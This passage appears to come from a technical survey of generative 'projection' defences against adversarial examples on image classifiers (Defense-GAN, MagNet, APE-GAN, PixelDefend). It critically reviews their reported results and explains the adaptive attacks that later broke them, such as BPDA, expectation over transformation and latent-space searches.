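| VAE | One pass through the decoder | Yes, at most $k$-dimensional; the encoder proposes a code | Lower bound | Not trained as one, though reconstruction discards some detail |
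| Autoregressive (PixelCNN) | One pixel at a time | No | Exact | No |
| Energy-based | A long random walk | No | Up to an unknown constant | Indirectly, by moving the picture towards lower energy |
| Diffusion | Many denoising steps | No low-dimensional range | Lower bound | Yes, at every noise level in training |

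## Cleaning an image by projecting it onto a generative model

A projection defence replaces the input with a nearby image that a generative model can produce, or to which it assigns high probability, and classifies that image. Four influential defences of this kind appeared in 2017 and 2018: MagNet, APE-GAN, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. Defense-GAN came last, but it fits the definition most closely and is the easiest to analyse.

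### The Defense-GAN algorithm

Samangouei and colleagues first train a Wasserstein GAN, with the gradient penalty, on the classifier's clean training images. This step uses no labels and no attacked images. The generator $G$ then stays fixed, and the defence handles each input $x$ as follows:

1. Draw $R$ random latent codes.
2. Starting from each code, take $L$ steps of gradient descent on $\|G(z) - x\|_2^2$, changing only $z$.
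3. Keep the code $z^*$ with the smallest remaining distance.
4. Give $G(z^*)$ to the classifier in place of $x$.

The restarts matter because the distance has many local minima as a function of $z$, and a single descent can end at the wrong digit. On clean MNIST images with 100 steps, accuracy was 70.4% with one start and 99.7% with 20.

Samangouei and colleagues argue theoretically that if the GAN has enough capacity and its training converges, the expected distance from a real image to the generator's range goes to zero, so projection should leave clean images almost unchanged. They only hypothesize that projection will remove the attacker's perturbation.

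The same search also gives a detector. Clean images should lie closer to the generator's range than attacked ones, so the defender picks a threshold $\theta$ and flags any input for which

$$\|G(z^*) - x\|_2^2 > \theta.$$

Against FGSM images, this detection method worked better with more steps and more restarts. It worked worse for small perturbations, because they are hard to distinguish from the generator's ordinary reconstruction error without many false alarms.

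### A linear example

Suppose the generator is linear, $G(z) = Az$, where $A$ has 784 rows, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, and 100 columns. Its range is a flat 100-dimensional surface. The point in the range nearest to $x$ is $Px$, where $P = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$, so no search is necessary. If the clean image $x$ lies in the range, then $Px = x$, and the defence turns an attacked image $x + \delta$ into $x + P\delta$. This removes the part of $\delta$ perpendicular to the range and keeps the part that lies in the range.

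Random noise is equally likely to point in any direction, and only 100 of the 784 dimensions lie in the range. Projection therefore keeps on average 100/784 of the noise's squared length, or $\sqrt{100/784} \approx 36\%$ of its length. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each pixel has a length of about 2.8, which projection cuts to 1.0. The detector measures the distance that projection removes, which is about 2.6, so this noise is also easy to detect.

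If the attacker chooses a perturbation in the range of $A$, so that $\delta = Av$ for some $v$, then $P\delta = \delta$ and the defence removes none of it. The leftover distance is zero, as it is for the clean image, so the detector fails too.

A typical attack lies somewhere between these cases. Suppose a classifier has a linear score $w^\top x$ and an attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$. Without a defence, the best perturbation points along $w$ and changes the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|$. If $w$ has a random direction relative to the range, projection reduces the effect of that perturbation to $\varepsilon\|Pw\|^2/\|w\|$, about 13% of the original. An attacker who knows $P$ will perturb along $Pw$ instead and change the score by $\varepsilon\|Pw\|$, which is about 36% of the original and 2.8 times the effect of perturbing along $w$.

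Even 36% is probably optimistic for the defender. A useful classifier relies on features of natural images, and a good generator can produce those features, so $w$ should lie closer to the range than a random direction does. If $w$ lies entirely inside the range, $Pw = w$ and projection gives no protection against an attacker who knows $P$. A real generator's range is curved, but small enough pieces of it are nearly flat, so roughly the same arithmetic applies to small perturbations.

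### Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Samangouei and colleagues ran their main experiments on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has small grey pictures of clothing in the same format. They used $L = 200$ and $R = 10$. The FGSM budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Their black-box attacker started with 150 images, trained a substitute network by querying the defended classifier for labels, and then ran FGSM on the substitute. The results for a small convolutional network, classifier A, trained on reconstructed images, were:

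| Dataset | Attack | Undefended | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | White-box FGSM | 21.7% | 98.8% |
| MNIST | White-box Carlini-Wagner | 14.1% | 98.9% |
| MNIST | Black-box FGSM, first substitute | 63.4% | 93.1% |
| MNIST | Black-box FGSM, second substitute | 54.3% | 91.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | White-box FGSM | 10.2% | 87.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Black-box FGSM, first substitute | 51.3% | 58.6% |
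| Fashion-MNIST | Black-box FGSM, second substitute | 36.5% | 47.9% |

Classifier A scored 99.7% on MNIST and 93.4% on Fashion-MNIST without an attack, so the white-box rows suggest that the defence almost solves the problem on MNIST.

The black-box rows cast doubt on that. Full access should make an attack stronger, and it does on the undefended classifier, but on the defended classifier the black-box attack is stronger, by 40 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST. An attacker with full access could ignore it and train a substitute, so robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at this budget was at most about 48%, despite the higher figure in the white-box row. The likely cause is poor gradients, as in other cases where a black-box attack beats a white-box one.

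There is a plausible reason for poor gradients. To attack the whole system, the attacker has to differentiate through the search for $z^*$. Writing $\mathcal{L} = \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$ and $\eta$ for the step size, each step is $z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta \nabla_z \mathcal{L}$, and its derivative with respect to the input is

$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial x} = \Big(I - \eta\,\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial z^2}\Big)\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x} - \eta\,\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial z\,\partial x}.$$

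The attacker must apply this 200 times. Samangouei and colleagues consider this difficulty a strength of the method, and argue that a larger $L$ makes the classifier more robust. Their evidence is that classifier A's accuracy under white-box FGSM was 94.7% with 25 steps and 98.8% with 200. But 25 steps also reconstruct clean images badly, which could explain the whole difference. Another classifier scored 92.7% on clean MNIST images with 25 steps.

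Another weakness of the Carlini-Wagner figure is that the attack was probably not running at full strength. It left the undefended network with 14.1% accuracy, while a well-tuned version normally leaves almost none.

Samangouei and colleagues reasonably attribute the weak Fashion-MNIST results to the perturbation budget, noting that a perturbation of 0.3 makes some images hard even for a person to classify. With 400 steps, a different classifier kept 88.4% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under black-box FGSM at a budget of 0.1, and 51.3% at 0.3. On MNIST, the same increase in budget lowered accuracy by only about 5 points.

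The comparison with adversarial training is also mixed. Training on FGSM images with the correct budget beat Defense-GAN against both substitutes for classifier A, for example by 96.5% to 93.1% on MNIST. For another architecture, its accuracy fell to 20.9%, while Defense-GAN kept 90.6%. This baseline used single-step FGSM rather than PGD, so the results are weak evidence of how Defense-GAN compares with stronger adversarial training.

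### Too many steps reconstruct the attack

One might expect a longer search to help, since it finds a closer image. For clean images it does. For attacked images the target of the search is $x + \delta$, and a generator that matches its target closely enough starts to copy the perturbation. Samangouei and colleagues measured this on MNIST under black-box FGSM, with 10 restarts:

| Steps $L$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
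|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

On Fashion-MNIST the effect is less clear. Accuracy under attack peaked at 55.2% with 800 steps and fell to 53.4% with 1,600, a difference within the reported variation. When the classifier had trained on original images instead of reconstructions, accuracy was still rising at 1,600 steps.

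With a linear generator, gradient descent recovers some directions in the range faster than others, which suggests how stopping early could remove a perturbation. Starting from $z = 0$, the share of the target recovered after $t$ steps along a direction with singular value $s$ is $1 - (1 - 2\eta s^2)^t$. For a strong direction with $2\eta s^2 = 0.1$, 50 steps recover 99.5%. For a weak one with $2\eta s^2 = 0.001$, 50 steps recover 5% and 1,000 steps recover 63%. If the strong directions carry most of the digit and the perturbation is spread over both strong and weak directions, stopping early keeps the digit and drops much of the perturbation.

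The defender then has to choose when to stop. In the table, the best $L$ is 1,600 for clean images and 400 for attacked ones. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that $L$ and $R$ may be hard to tune without knowing the attack.

### MagNet and APE-GAN: one pass through a network

MagNet and APE-GAN replace the search with a network that outputs a cleaned image directly. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses or filters an image and then reconstructs it, and trains it only on clean images. Given an attacked image, the autoencoder should produce an image closer to the clean ones it was trained on, which the classifier then labels.

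MagNet puts detectors in front of this step. One rejects any input that the autoencoder reproduces badly. Another runs the classifier on both the input and the autoencoder's output, and rejects the input if the two sets of class probabilities differ too much. The detectors are meant to catch large perturbations, and the autoencoder is meant to remove small ones.

Meng and Chen reported that MagNet had over 99% accuracy on MNIST under nine of ten attacks, and between 76.3% and 100% on CIFAR-10. Two choices inflate these numbers. They counted a rejected adversarial example as a correct answer, so MagNet scored 99.9% under FGSM on CIFAR-10 even though its clean accuracy was 86.8%. Some of the MNIST attacks were also very weak. With FGSM budgets of 0.005 and 0.01, the undefended classifier still got 96.8% and 91.1% right.

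More importantly, the attacker in these tests knew the classifier but not the autoencoder. When Meng and Chen removed the detectors and let the Carlini-Wagner attack use the autoencoder's parameters, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to essentially zero. They acknowledged this and argued that defending against an attacker with full knowledge was too hard for the time being. Instead, they trained eight different autoencoders and picked one at random for each test. An attack built on one autoencoder left accuracy above 90% on the other seven, and the random choice gave about 81%. That is close to the accuracy expected if the attacker guesses the right autoencoder one time in eight, since $\tfrac{7}{8} \times 92.5\% \approx 81\%$. They did not test an attack aimed at all eight together.

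The random choice helps only if the autoencoders differ, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, so the training loss penalises similarity between them. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) soon challenged MagNet's claims.

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, train their cleaning network on attacked images. The generator receives an FGSM image instead of a random latent code, and its task is to output the original. Its loss is a weighted sum,

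$$\ell = 0.7\,\ell_{\text{mse}} + 0.3\,\ell_{\text{adv}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{mse}}$ is the mean squared error between the output and the original, and $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ rewards the generator for fooling a discriminator that tries to separate cleaned images from clean ones. This makes APE-GAN closer to a learned denoiser than to a projection, because nothing forces its output into a low-dimensional range.

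Shen and colleagues report error rates, converted here to accuracy. On MNIST under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, APE-GAN raised accuracy from 3.7% to 97.2%. On ImageNet under FGSM with a budget of 8/255, it raised accuracy from 27.1% to 59.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 77.1% to 76.0%. The network generalised to some extent beyond the attack used in training, reaching 73.9% accuracy on ImageNet under the $\ell_2$ Carlini-Wagner attack, higher than under FGSM.

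That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because Shen and colleagues set the confidence margin $\kappa$ to zero. The attack therefore stopped as soon as it crossed the classifier's boundary, and a slight change to the image could undo it. They also had to store attacked images as exact decimal numbers, because rounding to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file seriously degraded them. All the attacks targeted the classifier without accounting for the cleaning network.

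### PixelDefend: searching for a more probable image

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, use PixelCNN, the autoregressive model that assigns every image an exact probability. They start from evidence for the conjecture behind all of these methods. A PixelCNN trained on clean CIFAR-10 images gave attacked images systematically lower probabilities, although it had no information about the attacks or the classifier. PixelDefend therefore looks for the most probable image near the input:

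$$\max_{x'} \; p(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon_{\text{defend}}.$$

Solving this exactly is infeasible, and a standard gradient-based optimiser usually ended with an image less probable than the one it started from. Song and colleagues instead use a greedy procedure that goes through the image one pixel and one colour channel at a time. At each step, PixelCNN gives a probability for each of the 256 possible values, based on the pixels already cleaned, and PixelDefend picks the most probable value within $\varepsilon_{\text{defend}}$ of the original. With the CIFAR-10 setting of 16, a value of 120 can change to anything from 104 to 136. The result is usually more probable than the attacked image but less probable than a clean one.

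On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8 levels, PixelDefend raised the accuracy of an ordinary classifier under the strongest of five attacks from 0% to 46%. The paper's headline figure of 70% also requires a classifier adversarially trained on FGSM images and a rule that leaves an image unchanged if it is already probable enough. Song and colleagues chose the threshold for this rule using knowledge of the likely attacks. On Fashion-MNIST at the same budget, the ordinary classifier with PixelDefend remained 83% accurate.

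In the PixelDefend tests, adversarial training on iterative attacks reached only 32% accuracy on CIFAR-10. At the same perturbation budget, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had kept about as much accuracy as PixelDefend did with an ordinary classifier, and PixelDefend was tested only against attacks that weren't designed to account for it.

Song and colleagues tried attacking the whole system by unrolling the cleaning procedure into one very deep network and running an iterative attack through it. This took about 10 hours for 100 images and returned the originals unchanged, because the gradients had vanished. They also argued that because the generative model and the classifier are trained separately, changes that make an image more probable should be largely unrelated to changes that alter its label. The failed attack is weak evidence that the defence works, since an attacker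 without usable gradients can barely search for adversarial images. Athalye and colleagues later broke the defence by approximating the gradients.

### Costs and the limits of simple datasets

The rows below give the claimed CIFAR-10 results for the three methods that have them. The rows use different classifiers and attacks, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Defence | Attack on the classifier alone | Accuracy under attack, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
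|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | Carlini-Wagner, $\ell_2$ | 0.0%, 93.7% (rejections count as correct) | 90.6%, 86.8% |
| APE-GAN | FGSM, budget 0.1 | 22.2%, 73.6% | 90.1%, 89.7% |
| PixelDefend | Strongest of five, budget 8/255 | 0%, 46% | 92%, 85% |

Defense-GAN can also lower accuracy on clean images, especially if the defender keeps an existing classifier without retraining it. On clean Fashion-MNIST images with 200 steps, a classifier trained on reconstructions scored 91.5%, and the same architecture trained on original images scored 83.7%. In theory the two scores should agree. The gap means that the reconstructions differed from the original images in ways that affected the classifier.

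The methods differ more in running time. MagNet and APE-GAN need one extra pass through a small network. PixelDefend cleaned 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics card. Defense-GAN took about 0.68 seconds for each 28-by-28 image at its standard settings, or nearly two hours for a test set of 10,000. *Invert and Defend* (2019) trains a network to propose the starting code, so the search needs very few steps. The same network also helps attackers because it gives them a differentiable substitute for the search.

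Athalye and colleagues argue that a classifier is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. They therefore reject the claim, sometimes made, that a slow defence offers protection because the attacker has to run it many times.

The most serious limit on Defense-GAN is the generator. Samangouei and colleagues warn that a badly trained GAN reduces accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Handwritten digits vary in a small number of ways, such as slant, thickness and shape, so a short latent code can describe most of them. CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs vary in more ways, including pose, background and lighting, and the generator's closest image may lack the details that identify the frog. Samangouei and colleagues did not claim that Defense-GAN is secure on CIFAR-10.

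Their one experiment with colour photographs used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, cropped to the centre and reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The classifiers sorted them into two genders. These faces resemble one another far more than the objects in CIFAR-10 do, but accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack still fell to between 74.7% and 82.1% across four classifiers that had scored about 95% or more on clean images.

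*A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2023) later extended the search to harder images. It starts from the Defense-GAN solution, then alternates between improving the latent code and estimating the perturbation. The paper shows one successful recovery on CIFAR-10 from a starting image of the wrong class, but one example is little evidence of accuracy across the dataset.

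MagNet, APE-GAN and PixelDefend could handle CIFAR-10, and APE-GAN even ImageNet, because their outputs do not have to lie in a generator's narrow range. They can therefore preserve details that a short latent code would lose, but they can also preserve more of a perturbation. Diffusion purification later controlled this trade-off through the amount of noise it adds.

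## How the projection defences were broken

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers broke MagNet, APE-GAN, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN with attacks that accounted for the cleaning step. Defense-GAN lasted longest, mainly because its search for a latent code is imprecise.

Athalye and colleagues developed most of the methods. They examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that were claimed but not proven to be robust to white-box attackers. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, which means the defence denies standard attacks a useful gradient but does not remove the adversarial examples. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partly. The remaining two defences both used adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove the claims made for either.

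### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because some operation in the defence is not differentiable. If a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, for example, moving a pixel from 0.43 to 0.44 doesn't change the result, since both round to 0.4. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD has no direction to follow. PixelDefend picks each colour value from a discrete list, which has the same effect.

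Stochastic gradients depend on random choices at test time, so a gradient computed for one choice can be wrong for the next. MagNet picks one of several autoencoders for each test, and Defense-GAN starts its search from random codes.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. Backpropagation through 200 steps of gradient descent, the standard setting of Defense-GAN, multiplies 200 factors together. The product is about $7 \times 10^{-10}$ if every factor is 0.9 and about 190 million if every factor is 1.1. PixelDefend has a longer chain, with one prediction for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

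Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing for lack of gradients:

- a single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one;
- a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images;
- random sampling, with perhaps 100,000 points per image, finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none;
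- a larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Defense-GAN showed at least two of these signs of unusable gradients in its original tests. Black-box attacks succeeded more often than white-box ones, and the Carlini-Wagner attack failed on most images even though its $\ell_2$ perturbation was unlimited. Athalye and colleagues read those tests as showing that the attack caused errors on 30% of images for the most vulnerable classifier and on under 5% for the strongest. A defence that shows none of the signs may still have unusable gradients.

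### Recovering a usable gradient

The defended system computes $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the cleaning step and $f$ is the classifier. By the chain rule, the system's gradient is the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image multiplied by the derivative of $g$. The classifier's gradient is usually fine, but the derivative of $g$ fails.

**Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA)** replaces that derivative. A cleaning step should barely change an image, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the derivative of $g$ should be close to that of the identity function, which is 1. This gives

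$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

In BPDA, the attacker cleans the current image $\hat x$, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to update $\hat x$. In the rounding example, suppose a higher rounded value would raise the loss. The true derivative is zero, but BPDA still pushes the pixel up from 0.43, and once it passes 0.45 the rounded value jumps to 0.5.

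The same idea works for any layer that lacks a useful derivative, if the attacker can find a similar function that has one. The forward pass must still use the real layer. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack did not work on PixelDefend at all. BPDA also tends to need more iterations than an ordinary attack, because each step is slightly inaccurate.

**Expectation over transformation (EOT)** deals with randomness. If the defence applies a random transformation $t$ drawn from a distribution $T$, the attacker raises the average loss over all draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a sample of $k$ draws gives an estimate:

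$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

An attack using ten draws per step cut the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a defence that randomly switches off neurons to 0% at the standard $\ell_\infty$ budget. Attackers can also combine EOT with BPDA. One of the nine defences included image quilting, a random and non-differentiable process that rebuilds an ImageNet picture from patches of clean ones. The strongest transformation in the paper that proposed this defence had kept over 60% accuracy, and the attacks cut it to zero.

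**Reparameterisation** avoids a long optimisation loop altogether. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the cleaning step leaves alone:

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \ \text{ for all } z, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)).$$

Searching over $z$ instead of pixels then removes $g$ from the gradient. For a defence that projects images onto a generator's range, the generator is the obvious choice of $h$.

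Some transformations have no obvious approximation $h$. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (Xiao and Zheng, 2019) uses such a transformation as a defence. The defence attacks a second, simpler network to create a heavily perturbed version of the input, then classifies that version. In Xiao and Zheng's tests, BPDA found adversarial examples when the transformation took one or two steps, and hardly any when it took more than four. They present the method as robust and attribute BPDA's failure to approximation errors that accumulate from step to step. But such errors would make BPDA fail whether or not adversarial examples exist, so the result is weak evidence of robustness.

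An attacker usually has to adapt these techniques to each defence by hand. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested in *AutoAdvExBench* whether language models could do this. Their agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those taken from real research code. With a stronger model, it broke 54% and 21%. These results are from March 2025 and too old to describe current models, but they suggest that applying the techniques to real code was much harder than understanding them.

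### MagNet and APE-GAN

Meng and Chen claimed only that MagNet would resist an attacker who did not know its autoencoders' parameters. Carlini and Wagner tested that claim in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*.

They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for one perturbation that worked against all of them. With $R_j$ for an autoencoder that cleans the image, $D_j$ for a detector's score and $\tau_j$ for the threshold above which it rejects, the attacker minimises

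$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 \;+\; c\sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x')\big) \;+\; d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\, 0\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the Carlini-Wagner loss for the wrong class the attacker chose. The last term is zero once every detector accepts the image. Carlini and Wagner trained against stricter detectors than MagNet's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, so that images which passed would probably pass MagNet's too. Summing over many autoencoders serves the same purpose as EOT, and Meng and Chen had not tested MagNet against an attack that did this.

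APE-GAN needed no special technique. Its cleaning network is smooth and takes a single pass, so they included it in the loss and ran the usual attack on the whole system. Both attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class for each of 1,000 test images:

| Defence | Dataset | Success rate | Mean $\ell_2$ change, no defence | Mean $\ell_2$ change, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
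| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |

The defences forced the attacker to make perturbations between 6% and 67% larger, a real but small gain in robustness. An attacker who would accept any wrong class could use smaller perturbations. The CIFAR-10 result for MagNet is less certain because the defence's published code did not cover that dataset, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it from the description.

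They also found that APE-GAN moved the attacked images farther from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8. (Both distances are larger than those in the table, and the paper does not explain the difference.) It darkened faint lines that the attack had drawn. APE-GAN had learned to undo FGSM perturbations, and nothing in that training stops it from amplifying other kinds.

### PixelDefend

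Song and colleagues had failed to attack the whole PixelDefend system because the gradients vanished, and they invited others to try.

BPDA avoids the problem because the attacker runs PixelCNN forwards but never differentiates through it. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 46% to 9%, slightly below the 10% expected from random guessing, with the same $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. The attack found images that the classifier still mislabelled after PixelCNN had cleaned them, which counts against Song and colleagues' argument that two separately trained networks would be hard to fool together.

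The attack also takes little time. At the reported speed of 3.6 images per second, 100 steps of BPDA require about 28 seconds of cleaning per image. Song and colleagues' failed attempt took about six minutes per image.

The two tests used slightly different systems. Athalye and colleagues used PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN with a trained model available, and a classifier with 95% clean accuracy instead of 92%. Neither change seems likely to explain a drop of 37 points. They also put PixelDefend in front of a classifier trained against PGD and found that it added no robustness. They give no separate figure for PixelDefend with a classifier trained on FGSM images, the configuration that produced its 70% headline result.

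### Defense-GAN with a perfect projector

For Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues first asked what would happen if the search for the nearest image in the generator's range always succeeded. A perfect projector returns any image $G(z)$ unchanged. The attacker therefore needs a latent code whose image is close to the original and gets the wrong label from the classifier:

$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z)).$$

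This is reparameterisation with $h = G$. Each step differentiates through the generator once, so the gradients neither vanish nor explode. The search started from the code that best reproduced $x$ and ran for 50,000 steps, which took under a minute per image. It succeeded on every MNIST image tested.

The mean perturbation was 1.46 times the size needed to fool the same classifier without a defence. Part of that increase is probably reconstruction error, because the generated image differs from the original even before the label changes. In principle, then, Defense-GAN modestly increases the distortion an attack needs. Athalye and colleagues therefore put the accuracy of the underlying principle at 0% and attribute any higher accuracy to the implementation.

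### The imperfect projector

These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Even when an image already lies in the generator's range, gradient descent usually stops at a slightly different code, which produces a slightly different image. The attack looked for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so its images probably lay just past the classifier's boundary, where a slight shift in the right direction restores the correct label.

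Athalye and colleagues then tried BPDA, running the actual search on the forward pass and replacing it with the identity function on the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 55%, far below the almost 99% that Samangouei and colleagues had reported for white-box attacks. Even so, 55% is only an upper bound on the defence's accuracy under attack, and there was good reason to think it was loose.

The linear generator from the previous section suggests why BPDA did badly here. BPDA replaces the projection with the identity function when computing gradients, so it follows the classifier's own gradient, which points mostly outside the range. A search over latent codes keeps the whole perturbation inside the range, which made it 2.8 times as effective in that example. A real generator is curved, so the numbers will differ, but the identity function is a poor substitute for any step that removes most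 of a perturbation.

A better attack would therefore search over latent codes and account for the projector's imprecision. In a 2018 conference talk, Carlini presented fully breaking Defense-GAN as an open problem.

### Averaging over the projector's errors

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, solved it in a 2019 revision of their paper. They kept the search over latent codes but added random noise to each generated image before computing the loss. For an image $x$ with correct class $y$, the attacker solves

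$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\mathcal{L}\Big(C\big(G(z) + \sigma\tfrac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\big),\, y\Big)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|G(z) - x\|_2}{784} \leq 0.0051.$$

Here $C$ is the classifier, $\mathcal{L}$ is the highest wrong-class logit minus the right-class logit, and $\tau$ is Gaussian noise rescaled to length $\sigma$. The noise represents the error of Defense-GAN's search. An image that only just crosses the decision boundary scores badly because some of the noise pushes it back. The attack therefore tends to produce images that stay misclassified after a shift of length $\sigma$ in most directions.

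The procedure has four parts:

1. Find the latent code whose image is closest to $x$, and start from there.
2. At each step, draw 100 noise vectors and estimate the average loss.
3. Move $z$ to raise that loss, and adjust a penalty weight that grows while the image is too far from $x$ and shrinks while it is close enough.
4. Repeat from several restarts and keep the result with the highest loss.

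With $\sigma = 0.5$, this attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images to 3%. The defence used Athalye and colleagues' settings, which allow 20,000 steps and 20 restarts for each projection. The original settings of 200 steps and 10 restarts give more variable reconstructions, so the attacker has to allow for larger errors. Against these settings, Jalal and colleagues tried six values of $\sigma$ between 1 and 3.5 for each image and reduced accuracy to 5%.

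The 5% figure may be slightly too low. Defense-GAN is random, so an attacker who makes several attempts on one image is more likely to succeed by chance. If the defence mislabelled an image half the time regardless of $\sigma$, at least one of six attempts would succeed with probability $1 - 0.5^6$, or 98%. When testing other randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues guarded against this by counting an attack only if it worked ten times out of ten. Jalal and colleagues do not report such a check. The 3% result used a single value of $\sigma$, so this problem does not affect it.

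*Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) later cited the attack as having broken Defense-GAN, but a citation does not independently confirm the result.

### Searching over pairs of latent codes

Jalal and colleagues derived their method from a more general one that they call the overpowered attack. The overpowered attack targets a simple defence called invert and classify. This defence works like Defense-GAN but rejects any input farther than $\eta$ from its reconstruction.

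Suppose an attack on this defence succeeds. There is a real image $x$ and an attacked image $x'$ at most $\varepsilon$ away, and the defence accepts both. Let $G(z)$ and $G(z')$ be their reconstructions. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between the reconstructions is at most the length of the route through $x$ and $x'$:

$$\|G(z) - G(z')\|_2 \;\leq\; \underbrace{\|G(z) - x\|_2}_{\leq\, \eta} + \underbrace{\|x - x'\|_2}_{\leq\, \varepsilon} + \underbrace{\|x' - G(z')\|_2}_{\leq\, \eta} \;\leq\; 2\eta + \varepsilon.$$

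With $\eta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1.5$, for example, the reconstructions are at most 3.5 apart. Every successful attack therefore corresponds to a pair of latent codes whose images are this close but get different labels. The overpowered attacker searches for such pairs directly:

$$\sup_{z,\,z'} \; \mathcal{L}\big(C(G(z)),\, C(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z) - G(z')\|_2^2 \leq (2\eta + \varepsilon)^2.$$

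The bound holds for whatever codes the projector's search returns, accurate or not, as long as both reconstructions are within $\eta$ of their inputs. If the maximum loss over all such pairs were small, no attack on a real image could do much damage. But proving this would require the exact maximum, because a gradient search that finds no harmful pair may have missed one.

A harmful pair doesn't prove that the defence is vulnerable, because neither $G(z)$ nor $G(z')$ has to resemble a real photograph, and the two may be up to $2\eta$ farther apart than the attacker's budget allows. Jalal and colleagues therefore had to fix one end of the pair to a real test image before they could attack Defense-GAN.

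An experiment on CelebA by Jalal and colleagues shows that a harmful pair does not always give a working attack. They searched for pairs of faces to which a gender classifier gave different labels, with $(2\eta+\varepsilon)^2$ set to about 2.46. After 10,000 iterations, 93% of the pairs were close enough to count, and in 57% of those the classifier labelled the two faces differently. But none of the images changed the answer of the complete defence, which Jalal and colleagues attribute to the imperfect projection. They also state that the overpowered attack reduces invert and classify to 0% accuracy, but given the CelebA result, that can hold only if the projection is perfect.

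Two details make the 57% less striking. The search's target was an average squared difference of 0.0002 per colour value, but pairs with a difference of up to 0.0005 were accepted. The faces also tended to combine features of both genders, and the two images in a pair often differed slightly in facial hair or how wide the eyes were. Some pairs may be ambiguous faces near a boundary where any classifier has to change its answer. These pairs later proved more useful as training data for robust classifiers.

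### How large a change the attacks on Defense-GAN allow

The 55% and 3% results both depend on a distortion of 0.0051 per pixel. This sounds tiny because it is an $\ell_2$ distance divided by the number of pixels. The actual distance is $0.0051 \times 784 \approx 4.0$. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that is enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white, or to change every pixel by 0.14.

Jalal and colleagues square the distance in their constraint on pairs but leave it unsquared in the constraint with 0.0051. Squaring both sides of the pair constraint makes no difference, but reading the other constraint as a squared distance would cut the limit from 4.0 to 2.0. The numbers in Athalye and colleagues settle the matter. They report the distortion for the undefended classifier as both 0.0019 per pixel and 1.45 in total, and $1.45/784$ is 0.0019, with no square. The following distances put 4.0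 in context:

| $\ell_2$ distance on MNIST | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1.45 | Mean change needed to fool the undefended classifier |
| 1.5 | Budget that Jalal and colleagues used to train robust classifiers |
| 2.1 | Mean change needed within the generator's range |
| 2.5 | Larger test budget, at which ordinary adversarial training kept 76% accuracy |
| 4.0 | Limit in the attack that left Defense-GAN 3% accuracy |
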